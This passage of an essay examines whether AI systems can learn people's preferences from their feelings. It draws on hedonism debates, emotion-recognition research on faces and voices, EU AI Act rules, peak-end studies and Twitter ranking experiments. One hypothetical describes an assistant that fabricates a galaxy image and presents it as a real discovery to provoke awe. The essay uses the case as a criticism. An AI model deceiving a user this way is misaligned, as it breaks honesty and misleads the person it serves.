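| De Brigard's students | Stay in; real life is Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers's students | Boris, happier in the machine | 55% |
| Rowland's participants | Boris, equally happy either way | 10% |

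The answers vary so much with the wording that no single percentage is very informative. *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018) describes how hedonists use this variation to argue that people have no widespread intuition against hedonism. That is a fair defence of hedonism about welfare, but Step 1 needs more support because it is the claim that *everyone* ultimately wants only feelings. Many people turned down the better feelings in every version except the prison one, where real life had little else to offer.

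### A preference that pleasure has shaped

Matthew Silverstein offered a more ambitious reply in 2000, arguing that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire for reality. For example, children might come to care about the truth because they learn early that false beliefs lead to nasty surprises. On this account, someone who refuses the experience machine is following a preference she has only because it once served her happiness.

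This may well be how some preferences form. But it is a claim about where a desire came from, and Moore's distinction applies. A man may love a harbour because he spent happy summers there as a boy. If the council now plans to fill it in, he wants it saved, and a device that gave him the feeling of those summers would not satisfy him. A system that tries to satisfy people's preferences has to work with the ones they have now, however they got them.

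Silverstein could insist that people who refuse the experience machine are still pursuing pleasure without knowing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this relies on unconscious desires that nobody has shown to exist. It finds a weaker version plausible, in which people refuse partly to avoid the distress of deciding to plug in. People who would love to see another continent sometimes stay home because they are afraid of flying, so a few minutes of dread can outweigh a lot of later enjoyment.

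### Which option would make you happier, and which would you choose?

People's answers about tanks and electrodes may be unreliable because the scenarios are so strange. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked about ordinary decisions instead. They surveyed 2,699 people, including 1,066 patients in a Denver waiting room, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey and 633 Cornell University students. The surveys included 13 hypothetical choices. One was between a job that paid $80,000 a year and allowed seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job that paid $140,000 and allowed six. For each choice, most people were asked both which option would make them happier (or more satisfied with life) and which they thought they would choose.

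The answers agreed 83% of the time on average, but the rate varied a lot with the decision. The table gives results for the students, leaving out those who expected to be equally happy either way.

| First option or second option | Same answer to both questions | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 95% | 3% | 2% |
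| Family visit or saving the airfare | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| More sleep or more income | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Sociable college or selective college | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Following a passion or a practical career | 62% | 35% | 3% |

If people wanted only to be happy, mismatches between what they choose and what they expect to make them happier should be mistakes, and those mistakes should go in both directions about equally often. They do when people choose between fruits, but in larger decisions the mismatches go mostly in one direction. More than a third of the students expected to be happier following their passion but would still have chosen the practical career.

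Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how the options would affect 11 other parts of their lives. Sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped to predict choices among options that students expected to make them equally happy. But expected happiness was by far the best predictor. A one-point rise on its seven-point scale was associated with a rise of 0.46 points on the six-point choice scale, compared with 0.12 for purpose, the next strongest predictor. Expected happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in choices, and adding all the other factors raised this to 41%. For the choice between passion and career, adding the other factors raised the share from 24% to 37%.

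A hedonist could say that the students who chose against their happiness were making a mistake, perhaps because a salary is easier to compare than a mood. Some psychologists interpret such results this way. But when Benjamin and colleagues asked, only 7% of the students said that any such mismatch in their answers was a mistake, though 23% thought they might regret one. The students also weren't just giving up a little pleasure now for more later, since the mismatch rate was 22% whether the question was about happiness in the next few minutes or in life as a whole.

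The exact figures call for caution because the choices were imaginary, and asking both questions together may have led people to exaggerate the contrast. When separate groups answered the two questions, the gap shrank by about a third. On the other hand, a person whose answers match at one income may give mismatched answers at another. Some of the Denver patients saw the same decision with three different incomes. About 12% gave mismatched answers at any one income, but among those whose answers responded consistently to income, 22% gave mismatched answers at one or more of the three.

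The 83% agreement also supports step 1 less than it seems to, because it fits two explanations. People may choose what they expect to make them happy, as step 1 says, or they may expect to be happy because they would be getting what they want, which is the third claim. A student who longs to be a doctor will probably tick medicine for both questions under either explanation. Only cases where the two answers differ can show which explanation is right, and most of those count against step 1. The agreement is still useful to a developer who treats feelings as evidence, since knowing only which option a person expects to enjoy would usually be enough to guess her choice.

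### Wanting what one will never feel

Some desires are for things that happen after a person's death. Suppose a dying mother puts her savings in a trust for her children's education. She will not live to feel anything about how they do, so it is hard to see how a feeling could be what she wants.

Hedonists usually say that a mother who saves for her children wants peace of mind now. Suppose a doctor offers her a drug that would make her completely confident about her children's future, so that she could spend the savings on a more comfortable room. If she wanted only peace of mind, she should take the drug and the room. I suspect most parents would be appalled by the offer.

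The hedonist's best answer is that even in this case, a feeling decides what the mother does. She has to decide before she takes the drug, while she still cares, and the thought of leaving her children with nothing is painful to her. On this view, she sets up the trust because that option is less painful to think about.

That may be true, and no choice she could make would disprove it. But it would only mean that her feeling causes her choice. She is still trying to get her children educated, and giving her what she wants requires someone to put the money in the trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that people could explain everything anyone does just as uniformly by some other motive, such as survival or self-improvement.

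A hedonist can defend the second claim instead. He can agree that the mother wants her children to thrive after her death but deny that their thriving then benefits *her*. Many people who aren't hedonists would find that reasonable. However, he must also accept that satisfying her preferences is different from making her life feel better, and step 4 treats them as the same.

Such desires may not be very common, or very strong when they compete with comfort. In one question, Benjamin and colleagues asked students to choose between a career that would bring fame and influence after death and an easier one with more income. Of the students who expected a difference in happiness, only 8% chose the legacy although they expected to be happier with the income, while 17% chose the income although they expected to be happier with the legacy.

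### Awe

Including awe strengthens Cowen's definition in one respect. Nozick complained that a life of nothing but pleasure could be shallow, and listed experiences we want that are unlike cheerfulness, such as being deeply moved by music or tragedy. Awe is another such experience, since it can be unsettling, even frightening, and people still travel a long way to see an eclipse. Cowen's definition can explain why they go because it covers more than cheerfulness.

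Awe always has an object, usually something the person takes to be real and vast. Suppose an amateur astronomer asks her AI assistant for the latest telescope pictures. The assistant has learned that she gasps at spiral galaxies, so it generates an image of one that doesn't exist and tells her it is a new discovery. She gasps, and for a minute she feels as much awe as she ever has. When she finds out, she will probably be angry, and hearing that her awe was genuine won't console her, because she wanted to see part of the universe. Nozick argues more generally that we want our important emotions to fit the facts.

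Someone can want awe without wanting its object to be real. Fear is usually about danger, but people who love horror films want the fear without the danger. Cinema audiences feel something like awe at planets they know an artist drew. If the astronomer had asked for a beautiful imaginary galaxy, the same picture would have given her what she wanted. Her gasp would sound the same whether she wanted a real galaxy or an imaginary one, so the assistant would have to go by what she had asked for.

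Amusement fits step 1 much better. A joke is just as funny when its characters are invented, and someone who asks for one may want little more than to laugh. Happiness is only sometimes about something. A good mood after a good night's sleep need not be, but a father who is happy that his daughter has recovered wants her to stay well.

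## Whether faces and voices show what people feel

Someone who asks an assistant for a joke may want only to be amused. If the assistant could tell whether she was amused, it would know whether it had given her what she wanted. According to step 2 of the argument, it can tell, because emotional signals reveal what people feel. Companies that sell measurements of these signals claim less, and psychologists disagree about how strong a claim is justified.

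### What the training labels record

A trained coder can check whether software has correctly identified a facial movement, and a panel of observers can check whether it has predicted the label they would give the face. Checking whether it has correctly inferred the person's feelings requires some evidence from that person.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Facial-R1*, trained a model to name the facial movements in a picture, explain what they suggest and then name the emotion. In the reinforcement learning stage, its reward had three parts:

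reward = score for the movements + score for the emotion label + score for the format

The model scored 1 on the emotion label if its answer matched the label already attached to the picture, and 0 if it didn't. The formula didn't include what the person in the picture felt, so if the label was wrong about that, the model scored 1 for giving the same wrong answer.

Releasebot's *Hume Release Notes* (2026) reproduces Hume AI's account of how it collected labels for faces and voices. For faces, people photographed themselves copying an example expression, then rated their own photographs and other people's. More than 13,000 raters supplied over a million ratings. But someone can copy a look of disgust without feeling disgusted, so even people's ratings of their own faces describe expressions rather than feelings. The voice recordings with emotion labels total more than 270 hours, most of it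 performed speech.

In November 2026 Hume AI launched an audio model that answers whatever question a developer writes, such as "Does the customer sound frustrated?" *Introducing the first audio-native decision model* advertises "the intelligence of millions of human listeners", and tens of millions of listeners' judgements helped to train the model. In an early test, it agreed with a panel's average judgement 70.7% of the time, compared with 56.5% for a single human rater. Its confidence was also well calibrated on the company's internal test questions, where answers it was 75% confident in matched the crowd's most common answer 74% of the time. So if the model is 75% confident that a caller sounds frustrated, that is a good forecast of what listeners would say, but it may differ from the chance that she is frustrated.

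Hume AI's *The Science of What a Voice Reveals* states, "Emotional meaning is defined by what human listeners perceive". That definition suits a company testing whether a synthetic voice sounds warm, because the customer is paying for how the voice sounds to listeners. But a caller can feel frustrated without anyone noticing, so the definition doesn't work for detecting her frustration.

Suppose 100 people phone a company and 40 of them are frustrated. Ten of those 40 keep it out of their voices, and 12 of the other 60 talk briskly, which listeners mistake for frustration. A model that always agreed with listeners would flag 42 callers, 30 of them correctly. It would be right about only 78 of the 100 callers, because it would miss 10 frustrated people and wrongly flag 12 others. Hiring more raters would not help, because averaging removes the disagreements between listeners, and here they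 all make the same mistakes.

Actors' expressions of the same emotion vary too. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Other people had rated the scenarios for 13 emotions. Only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately consistent and distinctive facial expressions. Viewers also judged the same faces differently when they knew the scenarios.

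Psychologists disagree about how regularly people's faces and voices change with their feelings. Unless the changes are regular, listeners can't be right about callers' feelings nearly all the time, and the gap between listeners and callers matters.

### How often angry people scowl

According to basic emotion theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman made famous, a few emotions each have a facial expression that people everywhere make and recognise. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes some of the early evidence. Researchers asked members of a preliterate group in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died, and Americans identified the emotions with high accuracy. This is good evidence that the two groups shared an idea of what grief looks like, but weaker evidence that grieving people look like that. *From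 seeing to showing* suggests that the theory's long dominance is one reason researchers have studied how people perceive expressions more than how they produce them.

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on whether faces show anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, including studies of remote societies, newborns and people born blind. They asked whether facial expressions are reliable and specific signs of these emotions. A scowl is a *reliable* sign of anger if angry people usually scowl, and a *specific* sign if people seldom scowl for other reasons. They concluded that people make the expected faces more often than chance, but not reliably or specifically enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face.

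In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett said that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives about 35% for people in urban cultures, counting partial scowls. At 25%, a system that relied on scowls would miss about three-quarters of angry moments.

The number of false alarms depends on how often people scowl when they are not angry. Suppose people on video calls are angry 10% of the time, and that they scowl 25% of the time when angry and 5% of the time otherwise, perhaps because they are concentrating. They would then be scowling and angry 2.5% of the time, and scowling but not angry 4.5% of the time, so they would be angry only about 36% of the time they scowl. That is still more than three times the overall rate of 10%, so a system that detects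 a scowl would have good reason to ask whether something is wrong, but not to assume it.

In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) combined the results of many studies of six emotions. In studies that coded complete expressions muscle by muscle, the average effect size for an emotion and its predicted expression occurring together was .13. Including partial expressions raised it to .23. The correlation between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly they showed it averaged .30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

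Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They point out that the association is larger than 76% of the averages reported by meta-analyses in personality and social psychology. They also think it would have been even larger if the main analyses had included studies of amusement and studies that compare the same person at different times.

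The two conclusions are compatible, because a correlation of .30 is large for a finding in social psychology and small for a measuring instrument. If feelings and expressions both follow a bell curve and correlate at *r*, then the chance of correctly picking the more intense of two feelings by comparing the expressions is

½ + arcsin(*r*)/π

At .30 this comes to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. An assistant might do better with a familiar user, since it could learn how that person looks when annoyed. The missing comparisons within one person therefore matter for AI, however they would affect the average.

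### Semantic space theory

Cowen thinks looking for six emotions with one facial expression each was a mistake. He and his collaborators developed semantic space theory, which treats each emotional response as a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers use data to find out how many dimensions there are. Amusement and joy might be two of the dimensions, and a response can lie anywhere between them.

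In 2021 he and others published a study in Nature, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, that used 6 million videos from 144 countries. Neural networks scored the faces for 16 kinds of expression, and the researchers compared the scores with what was happening in each video, such as a wedding or a sports match. Each expression tended to occur in particular contexts, and these associations were about 70% the same across 12 regions of the world. Facial expressions are therefore far from arbitrary. But nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt, so the study doesn't show whether a guest smiling at a wedding was happy or bored.

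In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) used webcams to film people watching short videos of births, accidents, practical jokes, landscapes and much else. Most participants then chose from 34 emotions to describe what they had felt and rated the strength of each from 1 to 100. The study collected 45,231 filmed reactions to 2,185 videos. It had 1,332 participants who answered in English, mostly from North America and Europe, and 61 who answered in Japanese.

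To count the kinds of feeling that the two groups shared, the researchers made two tables of average ratings, X for English and Y for Japanese, with a row for each video and a column for each emotion. They then looked for the set of weights α on the emotions that would

maximise Cov(Xα, Yα)

The researchers looked for the combination of emotions whose strength rose and fell most similarly in the two groups from one video to the next. They then looked for the next best combination at right angles to the first, and so on. They kept the 21 combinations that also held for participants they had left out of the calculation. These included amusement, awkwardness, boredom, relief and triumph.

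Those 21 are kinds of feeling that people reported having, but other counts from the same programme concern what people perceive in others. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found 28 dimensions of facial expression with distinct meanings, and Hume AI cites at least 12 meanings that American and Indian listeners both distinguished in tone of voice. The fact that observers can tell 28 kinds of expression apart doesn't show that the people making them have 28 kinds of feeling.

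### One face and many faces

Cowen and colleagues then tested whether the filmed faces could predict the reported feelings. Human raters and a neural network described each recording with 102 scores, and a statistical model used these to predict what the average viewer in the same country had felt during that video. Predictions from a single recording correlated with the reports at only 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. Averaging faces over enough people raised the correlations to 0.70 and 0.80.

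The researchers explain the difference by how much one person's reaction differs from another's. A single American recording captured *s* = 14.5% of the relevant variation in expression, and a single Japanese recording captured 3.1%. The average of N recordings captures

N*s* / (N*s* + 1 − *s*)

Multiplying the square root of this share by the correlation for very large groups gives the approximate figures for 10 and 50 faces in the table.

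| Faces averaged | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 10 | about 0.56 | about 0.39 |
| 50 | about 0.66 | about 0.63 |
| Very many | 0.70 | 0.80 |

A film studio that shows a trailer to 50 people can therefore learn a lot about how the audience feels by averaging their facial expressions. This works because everyone is reacting to the same video. An assistant could film its one user for years, but she rarely reacts to the same thing 50 times in the same way.

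The figures for single faces are low partly because people felt different things. Someone who laughs at a video that saddens most viewers may really be amused, but the test would count her face as misleading. So Cowen and colleagues also compared people's reports with their own faces and with the faces of other viewers. About 70% of what faces revealed about reported feelings was specific to the individual. This supports the view that a person's reaction is some evidence of how that person feels. The researchers leave open how strong that evidence is, because they couldn't tell how consistently people had reported their own emotions.

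Faces also showed fewer distinct feelings than people reported. At least 12 of the 21 kinds could be told apart. Joy looked like relief, fear looked like anxiety, and sadness looked like anger. The last pair matters for an assistant whose comments have just upset a student, because a sad student may need encouragement, while an angry one may have spotted an unfair remark.

Awe, one of the three feelings in Cowen's definition of preference, seems to have a recognisable expression. *The expression of awe* describes a study in which students in five countries imagined suddenly coming upon a huge waterfall and expressed themselves freely. They raised their eyebrows, smiled, dropped their jaws and moved their heads back. But they were expressing awe on request, so the study can't show how often someone silently looking at the night sky does the same.

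The two camps now agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Barrett and colleagues accept that faces carry social information and that people smile when happy more often than chance would predict. Cowen and colleagues write that their findings don't support treating facial movements as diagnostic of feelings. In Hume AI's *Episode 25 Myths About Emotion Science*, Cowen calls it a misconception that AI is being built to "measure our emotions". The two camps still disagree about why expressions vary. Cowen and colleagues think that an expression means much the same thing in different cultures but that people show it more or less strongly. Barrett and colleagues put more weight on context, and think the same scowl can mean anger in one context and something other than an emotion in another.

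Published tests of newer commercial models do little to settle this. In October 2026 Hume AI compared its speech model with ten others on more than 9,000 recordings from 32 public datasets, and Hume's model came first overall. The test measured how reliably a model gave a higher sadness score to a recording labelled sad than to one without that label. To test step 2, a company would have to use ordinary conversations, ask the speakers privately what they had felt, and report how often its model was right about each speaker.

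### Feelings people hide

Psychologists call the norms about which feelings to show, and how strongly, *display rules*. They affected even the webcam study, where some participants in the pilot said they had suppressed their reactions. The researchers then added an instruction to use the face expressively and react so that others could understand, so the correlations above come from people who were trying to be understood. A tired man using an assistant in a crowded train carriage isn't making that effort and may be hiding what he feels.

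Display rules, the norms for showing emotion, differ between countries. When the researchers trained a model on American faces and applied it to Japanese ones, its predictions of average feelings had a correlation of only 0.01 with the feelings people reported. After they adjusted each country's scores for its own average and spread, the correlation rose to 0.67. Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were over 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe than in Japan. An assistant trained on American faces might therefore underestimate how much a Japanese user enjoyed a joke.

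The adjustment is encouraging for Cowen's side because it suggests that much of the cultural difference lies in intensity. But the Japanese sample was small, and making the adjustment requires knowing whose norms apply. Guessing from someone's appearance or accent would be a bad method, since a woman who grew up in Osaka may have lived in Chicago for 20 years. It would be better to learn each user's own baseline.

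A baseline can't help when an expression suggests the wrong feeling. *Anger and Sadness Expressions Situated in Both Positive and Negative Contexts* gives the examples of parents crying with happiness at a birth, footballers who look enraged after winning, and people smiling because they are embarrassed. Other feelings have no distinctive expression. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* lists jealousy, envy, regret and schadenfreude among these. Failing to detect regret is a serious problem for a system meant to learn people's preferences, because people often discover through regret that they don't endorse what they chose.

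The same paper argues that whether an emotion evolved a visible expression depends on the benefits and drawbacks of showing it. People weigh similar benefits and drawbacks when deciding what to show, and software can change them. If a phone company transfers callers to a human agent as soon as they sound angry, people will learn to sound angry, and staff will learn to sound keen if their employer penalises them for sounding bored. The software would then be recording how well people had understood its rules rather than what they felt.

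### When the person disagrees

Hume AI's launch announcement for the audio model mentions a caller who says she is fine but sounds frustrated. The company suggests that an agent consider her tone as well as her words. That will sometimes be wise, but it leaves open which the agent should trust when the two conflict.

The model has no independent access to the speaker's frustration. If it was trained on listeners' judgments, it can predict that most people would think she sounded frustrated, but she could agree with that and still not be frustrated. If it was trained on speakers' own reports, any prediction that contradicted a speaker was counted as an error. Such a model could become very good at predicting what people say they feel, but nothing in its training would show that those people were mistaken.

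People are sometimes wrong about their own feelings, though. A man can shout that he isn't angry and admit an hour later that he was. If software predicted his later admission better than his denial did, that would be a reason to trust it in similar cases. But we would still be checking the software against what he said about himself, once he was calmer.

How far AI systems could infer feelings from faces and voices depends partly on what emotions are. *The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) contrasts basic emotion theory, which treats emotions as hardwired and genuinely displayed in the face, with the constructivist view that they are socially constructed. If anger is a fixed bodily program, a good enough instrument might one day detect it in someone who sincerely denies it. But overruling her sincere report makes much less sense if her interpretation of her own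 state is part of what makes it anger.

An assistant can usually act sensibly without deciding whether a customer who says "I'm fine" is frustrated. The phrase often means that someone doesn't want to discuss it, and the assistant can respect that whether or not it believes her. It can give a shorter answer or offer to transfer her to a person, both of which are harmless if she is fine. Telling her that she is frustrated would be presumptuous, and writing "frustrated customer" in her file would be worse, because other people might act on a judgement that she never had a chance to correct. For these purposes, the assistant should go by what she says, since she has the best evidence and will live with the consequences of a mistake.

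### The European Union's rules

EU lawmakers had doubts much like those of Barrett and colleagues. In Recital 44 of the EU AI Act, they expressed serious concern about the scientific basis of systems that infer emotions, because expressions vary between cultures and situations and even within one person. They called such systems unreliable, unspecific and hard to generalise. They also gave the imbalance of power at work and in education as a reason for banning emotion inference there. An employee, for example, is in a weak position to dispute what her employer's software infers about her feelings. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025.

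Emotion recognition remains legal in most other settings, although the Act classes it as high-risk. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required anyone who deploys such a system to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating, except in some lawful uses against crime. A call centre may therefore track its callers' moods if it tells them, but not its agents'. Article 50 doesn't require the call centre to tell callers what the system concluded.

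The Act's definition of emotion recognition covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. So neither the ban nor the disclosure duty applies if an assistant infers from the student's typed words alone that its comments have upset her, even if her school provides the assistant.

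## Whether momentary feelings match what people report, remember and choose

Suppose an assistant could read faces and voices well enough to record exactly what its user felt from one second to the next. Step 3 of the argument would then be true almost by definition, since nothing tracks a feeling better than a perfect record of it. But the record might still disagree with what she says she wants, what she remembers enjoying and what she chooses. If these measures nearly always agreed, designers could use whichever was easiest to collect. If they often disagree, satisfying her preferences by one measure will sometimes mean frustrating them by another, and Cowen's critics are right that his argument conflates several kinds of preference.

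### Sixty seconds of cold water, or ninety

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) compared feelings with choices in a cold-water experiment. Each of 32 male students held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In another trial he held his other hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the researchers gradually warmed the water to 15°C. This was still unpleasant, but less so for most of the students. The researchers didn't tell the students that the trials would differ, and they varied which came first. During each trial the students used their free hand to adjust a row of lights showing their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14.

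The students expected a third trial and had to choose which of the first two to repeat. Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose the long trial, even though it contained all the pain of the short one plus another half-minute of pain. In a repeat of the experiment without the lights, 24 of 37 people also chose the long trial.

The gentler ending seems to explain this. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who noticed little or no improvement, 5 chose it. Most students also said afterwards that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which can't have been true. They usually knew which trial had lasted longer, but they made little use of this.

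### The worst moment and the last one

Kahneman and colleagues explain these choices by a pattern that they had found in earlier studies. People's overall judgement of an experience roughly follows the average of its most intense moment and its final moment:

remembered discomfort ≈ (worst moment + final moment) / 2

This formula leaves out the length of the experience, which the formula for adding up moments includes. The two methods give different results when applied to the students' average ratings. The table uses the rating at 60 seconds as the worst moment and is calculated on the assumption that discomfort then fell steadily.

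| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Worst moment | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Final moment | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Average of worst and final moments | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Discomfort added by the last 30 seconds (points × seconds) | 0 | about 210 |

By the peak-and-end formula the long trial was better, and by addition it was worse.

People judge other people's discomfort in a similar way. In an earlier experiment, participants saw ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience. They thought the sequence 2, 5, 8, 4 was much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it only added five minutes of discomfort.

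Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) point out that this defies logic, since adding moments of misery should make an experience worse. To test pleasant experiences as well as unpleasant ones, they showed people 16 short films without plots, such as views of a coral reef or an amputation. Each film had a version of about 45 seconds and one of about two minutes. The average of people's feelings at the most intense and final moments correlated at 0.77 with their overall ratings of the pleasant films and at 0.69 with their ratings of the unpleasant ones. Once the researchers controlled for that average, length made almost no difference to the ratings. If conversations work the same way, a user may remember two pleasant hours with a chatbot no more fondly than twenty pleasant minutes. But the cold-water researchers think duration will matter when something lasts much longer or shorter than people expected.

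### Memories of a colonoscopy

In a 1996 study, Redelmeier and Kahneman looked for the same pattern in hospital patients, whose experience was more serious than watching two minutes of film or having a cold hand. *Back to Bentham?*, by Kahneman and colleagues, describes the part of the study in which patients in Toronto reported their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Afterwards they rated the total pain. These ratings correlated at 0.67 with the average discomfort at the worst and final moments, but at only 0.03 with the length of the examination, which averaged 23 minutes and varied a great deal.

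The worst and final moments of a procedure seem to predict patients' pain ratings whether or not the early minutes are still fresh in memory. Shadmehr (2013) summarises the study's results for 154 colonoscopy patients and 133 patients having kidney or other stones broken up. Some of these patients rated the pain again six months or a year later, and the worst and final moments together predicted these late ratings about as well as they had predicted the ratings given after an hour.

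Doctors also neglected duration. Their answers about whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic had almost no correlation with how long the examination had taken. The average of the outside observer's worst and final estimates predicted patients' later evaluations well. This is good evidence that outside observation can predict what patients will remember, but weaker evidence that it can measure the total they went through. People who rate a whole conversation with a chatbot may summarise it in a similar way. If so, a reward built from their ratings would barely reflect a long dull stretch in the middle.

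In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) later changed how colonoscopies ended in a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable, but less so than the earlier part of the procedure.

| | Usual ending | Gentler, longer ending |
|---|---|---|
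| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The difference in memory is modest but clear, whereas the difference in return rates over about five years could easily be due to chance. The difference in return rates became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and what the doctors had found. They then estimated that the gentler ending raised the odds of returning by 41%, with a plausible range of 2% to 96%.

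The trial also complicates the peak-and-end pattern. Remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain over the whole examination (0.56) than with pain at the worst moment (0.44) or in the final minutes (0.33) separately, so patients' memories seem to have reflected more than those two moments. Duration still correlated only weakly with remembered discomfort (0.10), even though longer examinations were no milder on average and so generally involved more pain in total.

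### When to take the instrument out

A doctor who has finished examining a patient can remove the instrument now or leave it in place for another three minutes. She should remove it now if she wants to minimise the pain he feels in the room, but leave it in if she wants him to say afterwards that it wasn't too bad. Both aims are kind, and she couldn't choose between them just by looking at a perfect record of his pain.

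Someone who adds up feelings can try to avoid the conflict by including later ones. Kahneman and colleagues allow this, and give the example of counting a safari in Kenya and the later slide shows and storytelling as a single outcome. A less unpleasant memory could spare the patient some dread before his next appointment. It could also make him more willing to have one, which could catch a cancer early. The three uncomfortable minutes might then be worth it in feelings alone. But the doctor would be relying on a forecast of the next five years, and the recording from the examination would add little to it.

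The patient's own wishes may also conflict. The cold-water researchers expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory, but that most who had been through both versions would choose to repeat the longer one. People usually give more weight to a choice based on experience than to one based on a description, but here the experienced patient's choice may rest on a faulty memory. The researchers leave open which preference should prevail. Perrett argues in *Preferring more pain to less* (1999) that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma, although they may upset some ordinary assumptions about pain.

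### Forecasts of feeling

Many choices depend on a forecast of how an option will feel, because the person has never tried it. People's forecasts about ice cream and lottery wins are often wrong, and the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson turned the study of such mistakes into a field called affective forecasting. In 1998 they and their colleagues reported that people overestimated how long they would feel bad after a break-up, an election defeat or being refused tenure (a permanent university post). Academics still awaiting a tenure decision expected it to make a large difference to their happiness, but those refused tenure in the previous few years were not much less happy than those who had received it.

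People usually know whether an event will feel good or bad, but they tend to exaggerate how strong the feeling will be or how long it will last. Gilbert and Wilson came to call this the impact bias. One explanation is that people don't foresee how quickly they will find ways to accept a disappointment.

Later researchers questioned how large the bias is. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that many studies had asked people to predict how they would feel about an event, then asked them how they felt in general. A voter may still be miserable about an election when she thinks about it but have a pleasant week overall. When Levine's team asked both questions about the event, people predicted the strength of their feelings much more accurately. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the bias also appears in studies without this mismatch. A 2012 reanalysis by Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling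 found that people who predicted stronger feelings than others also tended to have stronger feelings, even where people overestimated on average.

These two kinds of error have different consequences for an assistant. Suppose a man expects to enjoy one film at 9 out of 10 and another at 6, but would actually enjoy them at 6 and 4. He exaggerates both but still picks the film he would enjoy more, so his assistant can safely go by his choice. If he exaggerates one option more than the other, he may choose the worse one. For example, he might avoid a phone call that would upset him for an hour, and instead live with a small worry that bothers him every day for a month. A record of his feelings on earlier occasions could help him choose better.

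Health services face this problem on a large scale when they decide what a year of life in a given state of health is worth, which Kahneman (2008) discussed in a lecture. In Britain, as in most countries, they consult the public, most of whom have to imagine the illness. Surveys of patients give substantially different values. Patients know how the illness feels, but a patient who has adapted to losing her sense of smell may feel as cheerful as before and still want it back, so her cheerfulness is an incomplete measure of what the loss is worth to her.

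### What Twitter users felt, wanted and did

Asking people about something they have just read keeps memory and forecasting out of the comparison. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. At the time, Twitter chose tweets for each user partly by predicting which ones they would reply to, share or linger over. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets this system would have shown each participant, and also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed.

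Participants then saw both sets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated how angry, anxious, happy and sad it had made them, from "not at all" to "extremely", and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. The researchers then assembled a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that they said they most wanted to see.

The supplement to an earlier version of the paper (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) gives the effects of both rankings on readers' feelings, each compared with the chronological feed. The effects are in standard deviations, so +0.12 is a small increase relative to how much participants differed from one another.

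| How readers felt | Ranked by predicted engagement | Ranked by what readers said they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | +0.12 | +0.44 |
| Angry | +0.27 | +0.10 |
| Anxious | +0.12 | +0.08 |
| Sad | +0.09 | +0.06 |

In one study, Twitter's ranking made readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious, than a chronological feed did. The researchers had predicted that it would make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, since companies test their rankings for whether users come back. Participants wanted a slightly larger share of the tweets the ranking chose (65%) than of those in the chronological feed (63%), but a smaller share of the political ones (56% compared with 60%).

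Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the feed ordered by time. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which reuses the data, notes a common objection to such studies, that a ranking may simply reflect preferences it has learned from its users. That may be true of what users chose to do, but it doesn't fit what they said they wanted, at least on politics.

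This supports Cowen's position fairly well. He complained that engagement on social media doesn't show what people like, and here the feed people said they wanted made them a good deal happier than the one built on engagement. Their reported preferences roughly agreed with how they felt, but their behaviour differed.

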